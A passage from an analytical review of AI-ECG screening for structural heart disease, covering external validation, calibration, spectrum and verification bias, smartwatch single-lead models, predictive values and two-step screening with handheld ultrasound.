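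The choice of inputs and labels can also change an AUROC by more than the difference between two published models. In *rECHOmmend*, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the model's inputs. Otabor and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73 for aortic regurgitation when they counted blank report fields as healthy valves, and 0.63 when they used only scans with a recorded grade.

*Artificial Intelligence in Sports Cardiology* reports an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88 for Kwon and colleagues' 2020 model for left ventricular hypertrophy. EchoNext had an AUROC of 0.77 for a thickened wall, despite its much larger training set. Kwon and colleagues' model may be better, or their definition or patients may have made the condition easier to detect. Researchers would have to run both models on the same ECGs and check them against the same echocardiogram labels to find out which is better.

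## Does the accuracy hold in other hospitals, other patients and other devices?

Most of the best published results come from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The models usually do somewhat worse at other hospitals, and how much worse depends on the condition. In the most detailed independent test so far, which appeared in September 2026, Otabor and colleagues ran the Columbia mini model (EchoNext-Mini) on records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records are part of MIMIC-IV, a database that is free to approved researchers.

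### From one hospital to another

The Boston test included 45,878 adults who had an echocardiogram in the year after their ECG, half of them within two days. The median age was 68, compared with 64 at Columbia, and 69% were White, compared with 29% at Columbia. By the composite label, 47.2% had structural heart disease. The researchers did not retrain the model. They first ran it on Columbia's test set and reproduced the published AUROCs almost exactly, so a mistake in setting up the software is unlikely to explain any drop in AUROC in Boston.

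The composite AUROC was 0.790 in Boston (95% confidence interval 0.786 to 0.794), compared with 0.820 at Columbia. Reducing the maximum time between the ECG and the echocardiogram from a year to 30 days made almost no difference.

Two other models can be compared in the same way. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-lead network trained on records from a Beijing hospital and tested on 16,621 ECGs from a Tianjin hospital. The paper also lists results for a twelve-lead valve model trained on 400,882 pairs. The table gives the AUROCs for both models.

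| Condition | Mini model, Columbia | Mini model, Boston | Valve model, own hospital | Valve model, elsewhere | Single-lead model, Beijing | Single-lead model, Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced ejection fraction | 0.852 | 0.835 | – | – | 0.924 | 0.866 |
| Right ventricular dysfunction | 0.866 | 0.837 | – | – | – | – |
| Thickened wall | 0.734 | 0.679 | – | – | – | – |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.859 | 0.783 | – | – | 0.835 | 0.714 |
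| Mitral regurgitation | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.806 |
| Tricuspid regurgitation | 0.833 | 0.805 | 0.910 | 0.805 | 0.907 | 0.820 |
| Aortic regurgitation | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.845 | 0.751 | 0.928 | 0.639 |

For mitral and tricuspid regurgitation, the three models' AUROCs are closer together at outside hospitals than at their own. For tricuspid regurgitation, they range from 0.83 to 0.91 at the models' own hospitals and from 0.81 to 0.82 elsewhere. Some of the higher scores probably come from features of the local patients, machines or reports, so the outside results are a better guide to what a new hospital can expect.

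Accuracy fell most for aortic regurgitation in the single-lead model, partly because of small numbers. The Beijing estimate was imprecise, and the AUROC had already fallen to 0.807 in later patients from the same hospital.

The mini model's drop for aortic stenosis, from 0.859 at Columbia to 0.783 in Boston, is harder to explain. The Boston figure is not far from the 0.75 estimated from EchoNext's FDA results, which suggests that the Columbia figure was unusually good. Otabor and colleagues found that blank valve grades in Boston's reports were not responsible. They also found that the missing measurement of the ventricle's posterior wall does not explain the fall to 0.679 for wall thickness, because leaving out either wall in Columbia's data changed the AUROC by no more than 0.014.

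They also simulated a clinic with too few scanning appointments. If it scanned only the 10% of patients with the highest composite scores, 90% of those scans would show structural heart disease, and the clinic would find 19% of all cases. To find half the cases, it would have to scan 30% of the patients. They compared this with scanning patients in random order. Real clinics already see urgent patients first, so the practical gain would be smaller.

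### Blank fields in the reports

Boston's echocardiogram reports gave a grade for aortic stenosis in only 11.5% of scans. Where there was no grade, the researchers used the recorded jet velocity, pressure difference and valve area, which gave an answer for 92.5%. Of the 40,606 patients they would otherwise have counted as free of stenosis, 278 (0.7%) had it, and these made up about 12% of all the stenosis cases in the study.

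Aortic regurgitation was a bigger problem because most reports did not grade it. The AUROC was 0.730 when blanks were counted as healthy valves, but 0.634 among patients with a recorded grade. The 0.730 is probably too high, because people with blank fields tend to have healthier hearts and low scores, which makes them easy to classify. The 0.634 is probably too low, because sonographers are more likely to grade a valve when something about the patient concerns them, so even the graded patients without a significant leak are unusually ill. The true figure for this group should lie between the two. The AUROC for fluid around the heart was also higher with blanks counted as healthy (0.765) than without them (0.680).

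### Predicted probabilities that are far too high

The mini model ranks patients fairly well, but its probabilities for individual conditions are badly calibrated. In Boston, it gave patients an average probability of aortic stenosis of 40%, but only 5.1% had it. For fluid around the heart, the average was 39%, and 0.6% had it. The average predictions for the eleven conditions ranged from 28% to 42%, while their actual prevalence ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%. The composite was much better calibrated, with an average prediction of 44.4% and an actual prevalence of 47.2%.

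Columbia's own test set shows the same error, so it comes from the model, not from Boston's patients. A network's last layer adds a constant to the log-odds of each condition. For a condition that affects 5% of patients, we would expect this constant to be about log(0.05/0.95), or −2.9. In the mini model, all the constants are within 0.05 of zero, which corresponds to a starting probability of about 50%. Developers often produce this effect by giving rare positive cases extra weight in training, so that the more common negative cases don't dominate.

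A simple formula can largely undo it:

corrected log-odds = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + log(*π*/(1 − *π*))

*p* is the model's probability and *π* is the share of the training ECGs that are positive for the condition. For aortic stenosis, we can approximate *π* with 5.3%, the share in Columbia's test set, which makes the second term −2.88. If the model gives a patient a probability of 40%, the first term is −0.41, the sum is −3.29, and the corrected probability is 3.6%. A prediction of 80% becomes 18%. The correction shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

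On Columbia's test set, this correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 25 percentage points to 1.4. It also worked well for aortic stenosis in Boston, leaving a gap of half a point. But for right ventricular dysfunction, the average corrected prediction was still 11.3%, about twice the true share of 5.8%. A method called Platt scaling, which fits a new constant and a multiplier for each condition, removed this error as well, but a hospital needs enough of its own paired ECGs and echocardiograms to use it.

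A well-calibrated prediction can still be uninformative. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). After the correction, the mini model's Brier score for aortic stenosis was only 5% better than if every patient had been given the same probability of 5.1%. For the composite, it was 25% better.

The formula also assumes that the condition is about as common among the new patients as it was in training. In OxVALVE, 0.7% of participants had undiagnosed moderate or severe aortic stenosis. Using 0.7% as *π* lowers the corrected probability for the patient with a prediction of 80% from 18% to 2.7%. Even that figure is right only if people with stenosis have the same kinds of ECG in the community as in the hospital, and the same is true of people without it.

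### Age, sex, race and care setting

The AUROC for the composite varied more with age than with sex or race in Boston.

| Group | Patients | Had structural heart disease | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 |
| 65 to 79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 |
| 80 and over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 |
| Women | 22,309 | 42.7% | 0.801 |
| Men | 23,569 | 51.4% | 0.778 |
| White | 31,775 | 48.3% | 0.786 |
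| Black | 6,053 | 47.9% | 0.802 |
| Hispanic | 2,116 | 37.9% | 0.778 |
| Asian | 1,486 | 38.4% | 0.806 |
| Outpatients | 11,195 | 36.9% | 0.796 |
| Emergency patients | 13,191 | 44.4% | 0.785 |
| Inpatients and intensive care | 21,492 | 54.3% | 0.773 |

All three age groups have a lower AUROC than the 0.790 for all patients together. Their average, weighted by the number of patients, is 0.756. This gap of 0.034 is wider than the 0.02 at Columbia, so age seems to contribute somewhat more to the overall AUROC in Boston.

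The higher prevalence of disease in older patients cannot by itself lower the AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence. Otabor and colleagues think a different mix of patients is the more likely reason. Many 80-year-olds and inpatients without structural heart disease still have abnormal ECGs. For most conditions, He and colleagues also describe a steady decline with age, but their AUROC for a weak left ventricle rises from 0.91 in people under 50 to 0.96 in those aged 65 to 74, then falls to 0.86 in the oldest group, where the estimate is very imprecise.

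The similar results across racial groups are encouraging, especially because the Boston and Columbia patients differed so much. But two groups can have the same AUROC and different error rates, because a service normally applies one threshold to everyone. If healthy people in one group tend to score higher, more of them will get a false alarm. A Korean study provides an example with men and women.

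### A Mayo Clinic model in Seoul

*External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (2025) applied the Mayo Clinic's aortic stenosis model, with its original threshold, to patients aged 60 and over at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The AUROC was 0.85, the same as in the original study, although 88% of the Mayo patients were White and all the Seoul patients were Asian. Sensitivity was 83%, slightly higher than in the original study, and specificity was lower, at 65%.

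The researchers chose about four patients without significant stenosis for each patient with it, so stenosis was about five times as common as in the Mayo study (20.2% against 3.7%). The PPV was 37%, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it would be about 8% at a prevalence of 3.7%.

Based on the paper's counts, the model falsely flagged 44% of women without significant stenosis, compared with 28% of men without it. Sensitivity was almost the same for both sexes, at 82% and 83%.

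High blood pressure complicates the results further. The hospital had recorded it in 73% of the patients with stenosis but only 4% of those without, which is very low for people with an average age of about 75. Among patients without significant stenosis, the model wrongly flagged 62% of the 188 with recorded high blood pressure and 34% of the rest.

If only 4% of the comparison group really had high blood pressure, that group was unusually healthy and the test was too easy. If high blood pressure had been as common there as among the stenosis patients, and the false-alarm rates for people with and without it had stayed the same, the specificity would have been about 46% instead of 65%. It is more likely that the records were incomplete, in which case 65% may be about right. In either case, the high false-alarm rate among those 188 patients is consistent with high blood pressure and stenosis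 looking similar on an ECG.

### Why patients sent for a scan are a special group

Nearly all the patients in these tests had an echocardiogram because a doctor ordered one, whereas opportunistic screening is meant for people whose doctors haven't ordered one. This difference can distort the measured accuracy through spectrum bias and verification bias.

Spectrum bias arises when a test is evaluated in people whose range of disease, or of other illnesses, differs from that of the people who will receive it in practice. The Seoul study shows how much accuracy depends on the severity of disease.

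| Aortic stenosis on the echocardiogram | Patients | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,997 | 34% |
| Mild | 333 | 53% |
| Moderate | 552 | 71% |
| Severe | 543 | 94% |

The sensitivity of 83% is an average of 71% for moderate and 94% for severe stenosis, in a group where the two were about equally common. Severe disease is much rarer among people without symptoms, and accounted for only seven of the roughly 100 cases in Tsampasian and colleagues' study. If one in ten cases were severe, the Mayo model's sensitivity would be about 74%. It could be even lower, because more of the moderate cases in a screened population would probably be just over the cut-off. In Seoul, the moderate cases the model missed had slightly slower jets than those it caught.

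Spectrum bias can also make a model look worse than it is. Hospital patients without structural heart disease often have other conditions that alter the ECG, so they cause more false alarms than healthy people would. Moving a model from a hospital to the community should therefore lower its sensitivity and raise its specificity, and its AUROC could rise or fall.

Verification bias arises when the chance of having the reference test, here an echocardiogram, depends on the result of the test under study. Doctors in these studies usually did not see the AI-ECG's score, but they could see the ECG, and an abnormal ECG is a reason to order an echocardiogram. Suppose 10,000 people have an ECG and 500 of them have structural heart disease. Doctors order an echocardiogram for half of the people the model would flag and a tenth of the others.

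| | Disease, everyone | No disease, everyone | Disease, scanned only | No disease, scanned only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,900 | 150 | 950 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,600 | 20 | 760 |

Among all 10,000 people, the sensitivity is 60% and the specificity 80%. But researchers who have data only on the scanned patients would calculate a sensitivity of 88% (150 of 170) and a specificity of 44% (760 of 1,710). Most of the missed cases are absent from their data because nobody scanned those people.

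Researchers can correct for this if they know how likely each kind of patient was to have a scan. In the example, they would count each scanned patient with a flag twice and each scanned patient without one ten times, which restores the original numbers. Real decisions about who gets a scan are harder to model because a doctor may order one for a murmur or breathlessness, and neither appears in the ECG data.

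Both biases could affect the Boston test, where everyone had an echocardiogram. Almost half of the patients had structural heart disease, and 16% had an ejection fraction of 45% or less. By comparison, Antoniades and Chan estimate that about one in 20 adults over 45 has a weak left ventricle without symptoms.

### Studies in which everyone had a scan

The most direct way to avoid verification bias is to scan everyone, whatever their ECG shows, as the population study ELSA-Brasil did. *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* tested PRESENT-SHD, the Yale model that reads ECG images, on ELSA-Brasil participants and hospital patients.

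At the four external US hospitals, where 20% to 27% of patients had structural heart disease, the specificity was only 51% to 56%. In Brazil, where 3% had it, the specificity was higher (62%) and the sensitivity lower (88%, against 93% to 96%), as we would expect from both biases. Yale's own patients fit this pattern less clearly, because both figures were slightly higher for them than in Brazil. The AUROC in Brazil was 0.853, just below the range for the external hospitals. That result is the best evidence here that an AI-ECG can still rank people by risk when doctors have not selected them.

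The ELSA-Brasil result is not conclusive, because there were only about 90 cases. The study also recruited current and retired civil servants, who may be healthier than other Brazilians of the same age. Because the result is for a composite of conditions, it doesn't show how well the model detects each valve disease in such a group. Weak pumping, the easiest condition to detect, may account for much of the model's success.

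Other models may not transfer as well. Hughes and colleagues' network for detecting a low ejection fraction did much worse in the UK Biobank than at Stanford. The UK Biobank volunteers had heart imaging as part of the study, but the estimate came from just 96 cases. Healthy populations contain so few cases that even a study of tens of thousands of people can give an imprecise estimate.

### One lead instead of twelve

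A smartwatch normally records something close to lead I, the voltage difference between the two arms. The wearer touches the watch with a finger of the other hand to complete the circuit. This gives one voltage instead of the eight independent voltages of a standard ECG, and it omits the chest leads, where doctors look for much of the evidence of a thickened ventricle.

A study by He and colleagues compared single-lead and twelve-lead versions of their model. Across 13 conditions and three groups of patients, the single-lead AUROC was more than 90% of the twelve-lead AUROC in 93% of comparisons. This ratio understates the loss in performance because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. A model whose AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.72 keeps 90% of the original figure but loses more than a quarter of its improvement over guessing.

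Using one lead instead of twelve seems to reduce accuracy only slightly for weak pumping, where a single lead retained more than 97% of the twelve-lead AUROC. For aortic stenosis, however, the single-lead model had a sensitivity of only 18% in Tianjin, at a specificity of 94%. There were very few cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.58 to 0.83, so the model could be anywhere from nearly useless to fairly good at detecting stenosis.

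A second single-lead model from 2026, Wearable-Echo-FM, comes from Elianna Knight and colleagues at Yale. Brown (2026), in *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG*, reports that they trained it on 194,551 pairs of ECGs and echocardiogram reports from 77,378 adults. It first learned to match each lead I recording with the text of the same patient's echocardiogram report, then to predict specific conditions. Its AUROC was 0.894 for a low ejection fraction, 0.849 for a ventricle that fills poorly and 0.887 for a composite of weak pumping, valve disease and severe hypertrophy.

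The method did only slightly better than an ordinary network with the full training data, but much better with about 0.5% of it (617 to 1,251 ECGs, depending on the condition). It may therefore be most useful for rare diseases, for which hospitals have few examples.

Despite the word "wearable" in their names, both studies used lead I from hospital ECGs. A hospital patient lies still with electrodes stuck to the skin, whereas a watch has dry metal contacts and picks up electrical noise from movement and tense arm muscles. *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (2023) describes training a model on hospital ECGs with artificial noise added to address this problem. The model could still detect a weak left ventricle when a recording contained twice as much noise as signal. But added noise does not reproduce every difference between devices, such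 as how each manufacturer's software filters the signal.

### Tests with real smartwatches

In 2025 Yale researchers tested a model on Apple Watch recordings. They trained it on one lead from more than 266,000 hospital ECGs, then recruited 600 people who each made a 30-second recording, according to HealthDay's *AI powered smartwatch can detect heart disease*. The model's AUROC appears to have been 0.88, which HealthDay reports as "88% accurate", although AUROC is not the share of people classified correctly. The sensitivity was 86%.

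Few of the 600 participants had structural heart disease. Particle News' *Yale AI uses smartwatch ECGs to detect structural heart disease* (2025), a brief secondhand summary, lists 15 people with a low ejection fraction, five with severe left-sided valve disease and one with severe hypertrophy. These add up to 21, or 3.5%, although the same summary gives a figure of about 5%. If there were 21 cases, a sensitivity of 86% means that the model detected 18 of them, and the true sensitivity could be from about 65% to 95%. Five cases of valve disease are far too few to show whether a watch can detect it, so the study is mainly evidence about weak pumping.

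Particle News also reports 92% for single-lead signals from hospital equipment, compared with 88% for the watch. Noise and differences between devices could explain the gap, but so could chance or a different group of patients.

The American Heart Association's *#ScientificSessions26 Late-Breaking Science announced* (2026) lists two newer studies for its meeting on 9 November 2026, with titles but no results. PROVAR+ externally tests a model that uses remotely transmitted ECGs to decide who should have an echocardiogram first in underserved populations. WATCH-LV tests whether watches from different manufacturers can detect a weak left ventricle, and includes repeated recordings at home. Repeated recordings matter because watch owners can take an ECG every day, and if noise makes the score vary between recordings, each extra test gives a person with a healthy heart another chance of a false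 alarm.

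## What does a positive or negative result mean for the person screened?

The probability that a patient with a flagged ECG has the disease depends on how common the disease is among similar people, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity.

### From accuracy to the chance of disease

Let π be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Of everyone tested, a share π·Se have the disease and get a flag, and a share (1 − π)(1 − Sp) get a flag without having it. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two, and the NPV follows in the same way:

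PPV = π·Se / [π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)]

NPV = (1 − π)·Sp / [(1 − π)·Sp + π(1 − Se)]

In the study that supported its clearance, EchoNext's output for moderate or severe aortic stenosis had a sensitivity of 54.9% and a specificity of 80.1%, and 4.5% of the patients had the condition. The table applies this sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people, first at a prevalence of 4.5% and then at 1%, which is closer to the 0.7% OxVALVE found among older people with no valve diagnosis.

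| Per 10,000 people | 4.5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Stenosis, flagged | 247 | 55 |
| Stenosis, missed | 203 | 45 |
| No stenosis, flagged | 1,900 | 1,970 |
| No stenosis, not flagged | 7,650 | 7,930 |
| Chance of stenosis with a flag (PPV) | 11.5% | 2.7% |
| Chance of stenosis without a flag | 2.6% | 0.6% |

At a prevalence of 4.5%, a flag raises the chance of stenosis to about 12%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.6%. At a prevalence of 1%, there are 36 false flags for every case found. Some of the missed patients would still get the general flag.

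Likelihood ratios describe how much a result changes the chance of disease, whatever the prevalence. The positive ratio is Se/(1 − Sp), and the negative ratio is (1 − Se)/Sp. They apply to odds, which are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

For aortic stenosis, the positive ratio is 0.549/0.199, or 2.8. A prevalence of 4.5% equals odds of 0.047, and multiplying by 2.8 gives odds of 0.13, or a probability of 11.5%, as in the table. A ratio of 1 would mean the result does not change the probability. Doctors commonly treat a positive ratio above 10 or a negative ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence, and none of EchoNext's outputs comes close to either threshold.

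| Output | Prevalence | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 3.0 | 0.35 | 61.6% | 84.6% |
| Weak left ventricle | 11.3% | 4.1 | 0.25 | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Weak right ventricle | 3.0% | 4.4 | 0.28 | 12.1% | 99.2% |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 8.9% | 3.4 | 0.44 | 25.3% | 95.9% |
| Valve regurgitation | 16.4% | 3.6 | 0.50 | 42.2% | 91.2% |
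| Aortic stenosis | 4.5% | 2.8 | 0.56 | 11.8% | 97.4% |
| Severe left ventricular hypertrophy | 5.9% | 2.6 | 0.64 | 14.2% | 96.2% |

The predictive values come from the FDA summary, whose PPV for stenosis differs slightly from the calculation above, probably because of rounding. The summary also gives PPVs recalculated at lower prevalence for two conditions. For valve regurgitation, the PPV falls from 42.2% to 24.4% at a prevalence of 8.2%, and to 16.0% at a prevalence of 5.0%. For pulmonary hypertension, it falls from 25.3% to 13.2% at a prevalence of 4.3%, and to 9.5% at a prevalence of 3.0%. The summary gives no recalculated values for aortic stenosis or for structural heart disease as a whole.

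These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence falls. Outside hospitals, sensitivity will probably fall, which lowers the PPV, and specificity will probably rise, which raises it. PRESENT-SHD's results in ELSA-Brasil don't depend on this assumption, because no doctor had selected the participants. Only 3% of them had structural heart disease, and the published accuracy implies that about 7% of those flagged had it.

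### Why an NPV of 97% is weak evidence

EchoNext's negative predictive value for aortic stenosis is 97.4%, but 95.5% of the patients in the study did not have significant stenosis. A negative result therefore raises the probability that a patient is free of it by less than two percentage points. At a prevalence of 1%, that probability would already be 99% before any ECG was read.

The negative likelihood ratio is a better guide than the NPV, which is almost the same for stenosis and a weak left ventricle. For stenosis the ratio is 0.56, so a negative result reduces the odds of disease by a little under half. For a weak left ventricle it is 0.25, so a negative result is much more informative and lowers the chance of disease from 11.3% to 3.0%.

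A patient who already has a good reason to have an echocardiogram still needs one after a negative AI-ECG result. Suppose a doctor hears a murmur and estimates a 40% chance of aortic stenosis. If the likelihood ratio is the same in such patients, a negative result lowers that chance only to 27%. Under EchoNext's approved use, its results "are not intended to rule-out SHD [structural heart disease] follow-up".

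### What a general flag tells a doctor

The composite has by far the highest PPV in the table, mainly because its target is common, as with *rECHOmmend*. The composite's positive likelihood ratio is barely higher than the one for aortic stenosis. If 34.8% of patients had aortic stenosis, the stenosis output would have a PPV of about 60%.

A high PPV is still useful when the next step is an echocardiogram, which can reveal any of the conditions, because fewer patients then have a scan that finds nothing. Abbaoui and colleagues describe a simulation in which the *rECHOmmend* model, applied to old records, flagged 11% of patients with no known structural disease. Of those flagged, 41% were found to have structural disease on an echocardiogram within a year.

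But the general flag does little to help a doctor decide how soon to scan or what to tell the patient in the meantime. A patient with severe aortic stenosis may need a new valve within months, while one with a moderate tricuspid leak may need only monitoring. EchoNext's more specific outputs are meant to help with these decisions, but they are much less reliable. In the clearance study, 88% of the patients flagged for aortic stenosis did not have it.

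The composite also has the lowest NPV in the table. About 15% of the patients without a general flag had structural heart disease, so the absence of a flag did not reliably rule it out in that group.

### Moving the threshold

We can estimate how other thresholds would perform for aortic stenosis by assuming, as in the earlier AUROC estimates, that the scores of people with and without stenosis follow two bell curves of equal width. The table again covers 10,000 people, 450 of whom have stenosis.

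| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 95% | 112 | 338 | 478 | 19% |
| As cleared | 55% | 80% | 247 | 203 | 1,900 | 12% |
| Low | 75% | 62% | 338 | 112 | 3,671 | 8% |
| Very low | 90% | 38% | 405 | 45 | 5,951 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from the cleared value to the lowest one finds 158 more cases but takes about 4,200 more scans, or 27 per extra case. Scanning people at random would take only 22 per case. The people added by the lower threshold all have fairly low scores, so they are less likely than average to have stenosis.

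The PPV is an average over everyone flagged, and a person who only just crosses the threshold has a lower chance of disease. Under the same assumption, a score exactly at the cleared threshold is 1.4 times as likely in someone with stenosis as in someone without it, which gives a 6% chance of stenosis, about half the PPV. EchoNext reports only yes or no, so the doctor cannot tell a borderline score from a very high one.

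Choosing a threshold also means judging how many unnecessary scans one extra case is worth. A borderline patient with a 6% chance of stenosis has odds of about 1 to 15, so flagging them makes sense only if finding one case justifies at least 15 scans of people without stenosis. At a prevalence of 1%, the same threshold implies about 70 such scans per case, so a clinic that uses the hospital threshold on the general public accepts far more unnecessary scans for each extra case, perhaps without realising it.

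### Choosing whom to screen

Running the software only on people who are more likely to have the disease also raises the PPV. The simplest rule is a minimum age. At OxVALVE's rates of undiagnosed valve disease, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the chance of moderate or severe disease from 3.3% to about 9% in people aged 65 to 74, and from 11.9% to about 29% in those aged 75 or older.

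*TARGET-AI*, a project at Yale School of Medicine, uses the whole health record instead. Its first model learned from 118 million coded events in the records of 159,322 people, and it identifies patients at high risk. A second model, trained on 754,533 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, then looks for disease in an image of the ECG. Oikonomou, Batinica and colleagues, in *target-ai-shared*, the project's public code, compare three strategies:

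- use the ECG alone;
- feed the ECG and the health record into one classifier;
- use the record as a gate, so that only patients above a certain risk go on to the ECG model. The gate is set to let through 90% of those with the disease.

The researchers tested the system on 5,198 Yale patients referred for their first echocardiogram and on 33,518 UK Biobank participants who had an ECG and a heart MRI. At Yale, using the record to choose whom to screen reduced false positives by a median of 87.8% across disease labels. In the UK Biobank, the reduction was 61.7%, and sensitivity was reportedly preserved.

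The UK Biobank figure is the better guide to opportunistic screening because every Yale patient already had a referral. In the 4.5% example, a 61.7% reduction would cut false flags for aortic stenosis from 1,900 to about 730. The PPV would rise from 12% to 25% if the software still found all 247 cases, or to 23% if the gate excluded a tenth of them. This estimate is rough because *TARGET-AI* uses a different ECG model and its figure is a median over many conditions.

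The way the researchers set the thresholds also affects the comparison. For each strategy, they chose the ECG threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of missed cases. The formula gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, but a screening service would normally accept several unnecessary scans to find one case. The reduction in false positives could be different at a threshold chosen for higher sensitivity.

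When a service uses both the record and the ECG, some information is counted twice, because record models and ECG models both give older people higher scores. Once the record-based gate has selected mostly older patients, the ECG adds less information, and its likelihood ratio within that group will be lower than in the whole population. The gate may also work poorly for people who rarely see a doctor, because their records contain little information, and these people are among the most likely to have undiagnosed disease.

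### Adding a brief ultrasound scan

A cheap second test can remove many false positives before anyone books a full echocardiogram. *Integrating AI-ECG and point-of-care cardiac ultrasound for screening structural heart disease* (Alexandrino, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach in the Mayo Clinic's outpatient ECG laboratory. Two junior doctors with no experience of heart ultrasound trained for two days, then scanned patients with a handheld device just after their ECG. Each scan took about six minutes, and a cardiologist reviewed the images later. Separate AI-ECG models looked for a weak left ventricle, aortic stenosis, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and cardiac amyloidosis.

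Of the 486 patients, 286 also had a full echocardiogram, and 50 of those had at least one of the target conditions. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI-ECG alone | AI-ECG, then handheld ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with disease | 40 | 34 |
| Flagged, without disease | 85 | 19 |
| Missed | 10 | 16 |
| PPV | 32% | 64% |
| NPV | 94% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 68% |
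| Specificity | 64% | 92% |

The second test removed 66 of the 85 false positives, but it also lost six of the 40 cases that the ECG had found, which raised the number of missed cases by more than half. Alexandrino and colleagues nevertheless describe the approach as maintaining sensitivity. The NPV hardly changed, which again shows how little it reflects missed cases when most people are healthy.

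For aortic stenosis alone, the PPV rose from 38% to 64% and the NPV fell from 89% to 84%. An NPV of 84% would mean more than 30 missed cases of stenosis, which seems too many when only 50 patients had any target condition, so the stenosis figures may include milder disease.

Many of the patients already had a heart diagnosis, so they were not typical of people with undiagnosed disease either. The AI-ECG models flagged 44% of patients who had a full echocardiogram, compared with 18% of the rest. The PPV would probably be lower in a general practice. The researchers calculate that one in eight patients would be referred for a full echocardiogram, but that is not the proportion with confirmed disease. A prospective trial of the two-step approach is under way.

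AI can also guide the person holding the ultrasound probe and interpret the pictures. In *Smarter FoCUS*, Kane, Borgeson and colleagues gave people with no clinical experience four hours of training and asked them to scan 496 adults referred for an echocardiogram. The median scan took four minutes. Experts reviewed only the 15.1% of scans that the AI found abnormal or could not interpret. For detecting an ejection fraction below 40%, the sensitivity was 96.2% and the PPV was 54.3%, although only 28 people had one that low.

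Mayo Clinic's *AI-assisted approach helps novice users capture heart ultrasound images, identify aortic stenosis* describes a larger study from 2026. Nine research staff, also with four hours of training, used AI guidance to look for moderate or severe stenosis, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 96%. Yesil's *AI Guides Novices to Spot Aortic Stenosis* (2026) reports 1,302 scans and a PPV of 49.4% for the AI alone, which rose to 91.1% after an expert reviewed the positive scans. The expert also ruled out some patients who did have stenosis.

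We can use these figures to compare three ways to screen the 10,000 people in the first example, 450 of whom have aortic stenosis. The comparison assumes that the ECG and the ultrasound make errors independently.

| Strategy | Handheld scans | Full echocardiograms | Cases found | Share of full echocardiograms that find stenosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext, then full echocardiogram | 0 | 2,147 | 247 | 12% |
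| EchoNext, then handheld, then full | 2,147 | 306 | 230 | 75% |
| Handheld for everyone, then full | 10,000 | 801 | 419 | 52% |

Adding the handheld scan cuts the number of full echocardiograms by 86% and misses only 17 more cases. However, most of the missed cases are lost at the ECG step, because people with a negative ECG don't get the second test. Giving everyone a handheld scan would find far more stenosis but would require almost 8,000 more brief scans. The ECG's advantage is that many people have one for other reasons.

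Real results would probably be worse than the middle row. People with a false ECG flag are more likely than others to have a thickened valve or mild stenosis, which can also look like significant stenosis on a quick scan. DETECT-AS, a study in primary care, will test a portable one-lead ECG and AI-assisted handheld ultrasound in people aged 70 and over. Yale University's *Deep Learning Enhanced Detection of Aortic Stenosis* gives a planned enrolment of 410 people. If 3% of participants have moderate or severe stenosis, the study will include only about 12 cases, so its estimate of sensitivity will be imprecise unless the researchers recruit people at higher risk.

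Another possible second test is a stethoscope with AI software, which picks up valve sounds directly. *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection* (Hodson, 2026) reports that such a stethoscope detected murmurs from moderate or severe valve disease with 92.3% sensitivity in 357 primary-care patients, versus 46.2% with an ordinary stethoscope. Those percentages would fit 12 and 6 cases detected out of only 13.

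### What false results cost patients

A false flag leads directly to an appointment, a scan of 30 to 45 minutes, perhaps a bill, and some weeks of worry while waiting. There is little evidence on how much this matters to patients. Pathwai's clearance study and the study by Alexandrino and colleagues measured accuracy, and neither reports on anxiety, expense or delayed diagnoses.

A scan prompted by a false flag often finds something minor. If mild valve disease were as common among the 1,900 people with false flags for aortic stenosis as it was in OxVALVE, more than 800 of them would learn they had it. Even if the disease does no harm, the diagnosis can lead to years of repeat scans and could make a healthy person feel ill.

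Some false positives lead to useful findings. Of the 19 patients with false positives after both tests in Alexandrino and colleagues' study, 17 had some other abnormality. Eight had mild stenosis or a thickened aortic valve, six had a thickened heart wall without either of the two target diseases, two had a section of heart muscle that moved abnormally, and one had severe failure of the right ventricle. The abstract describes all 17 as having less than moderate disease, which is clearly wrong for the patient with right ventricular failure. That patient benefited from the false positive if the condition was not already known.

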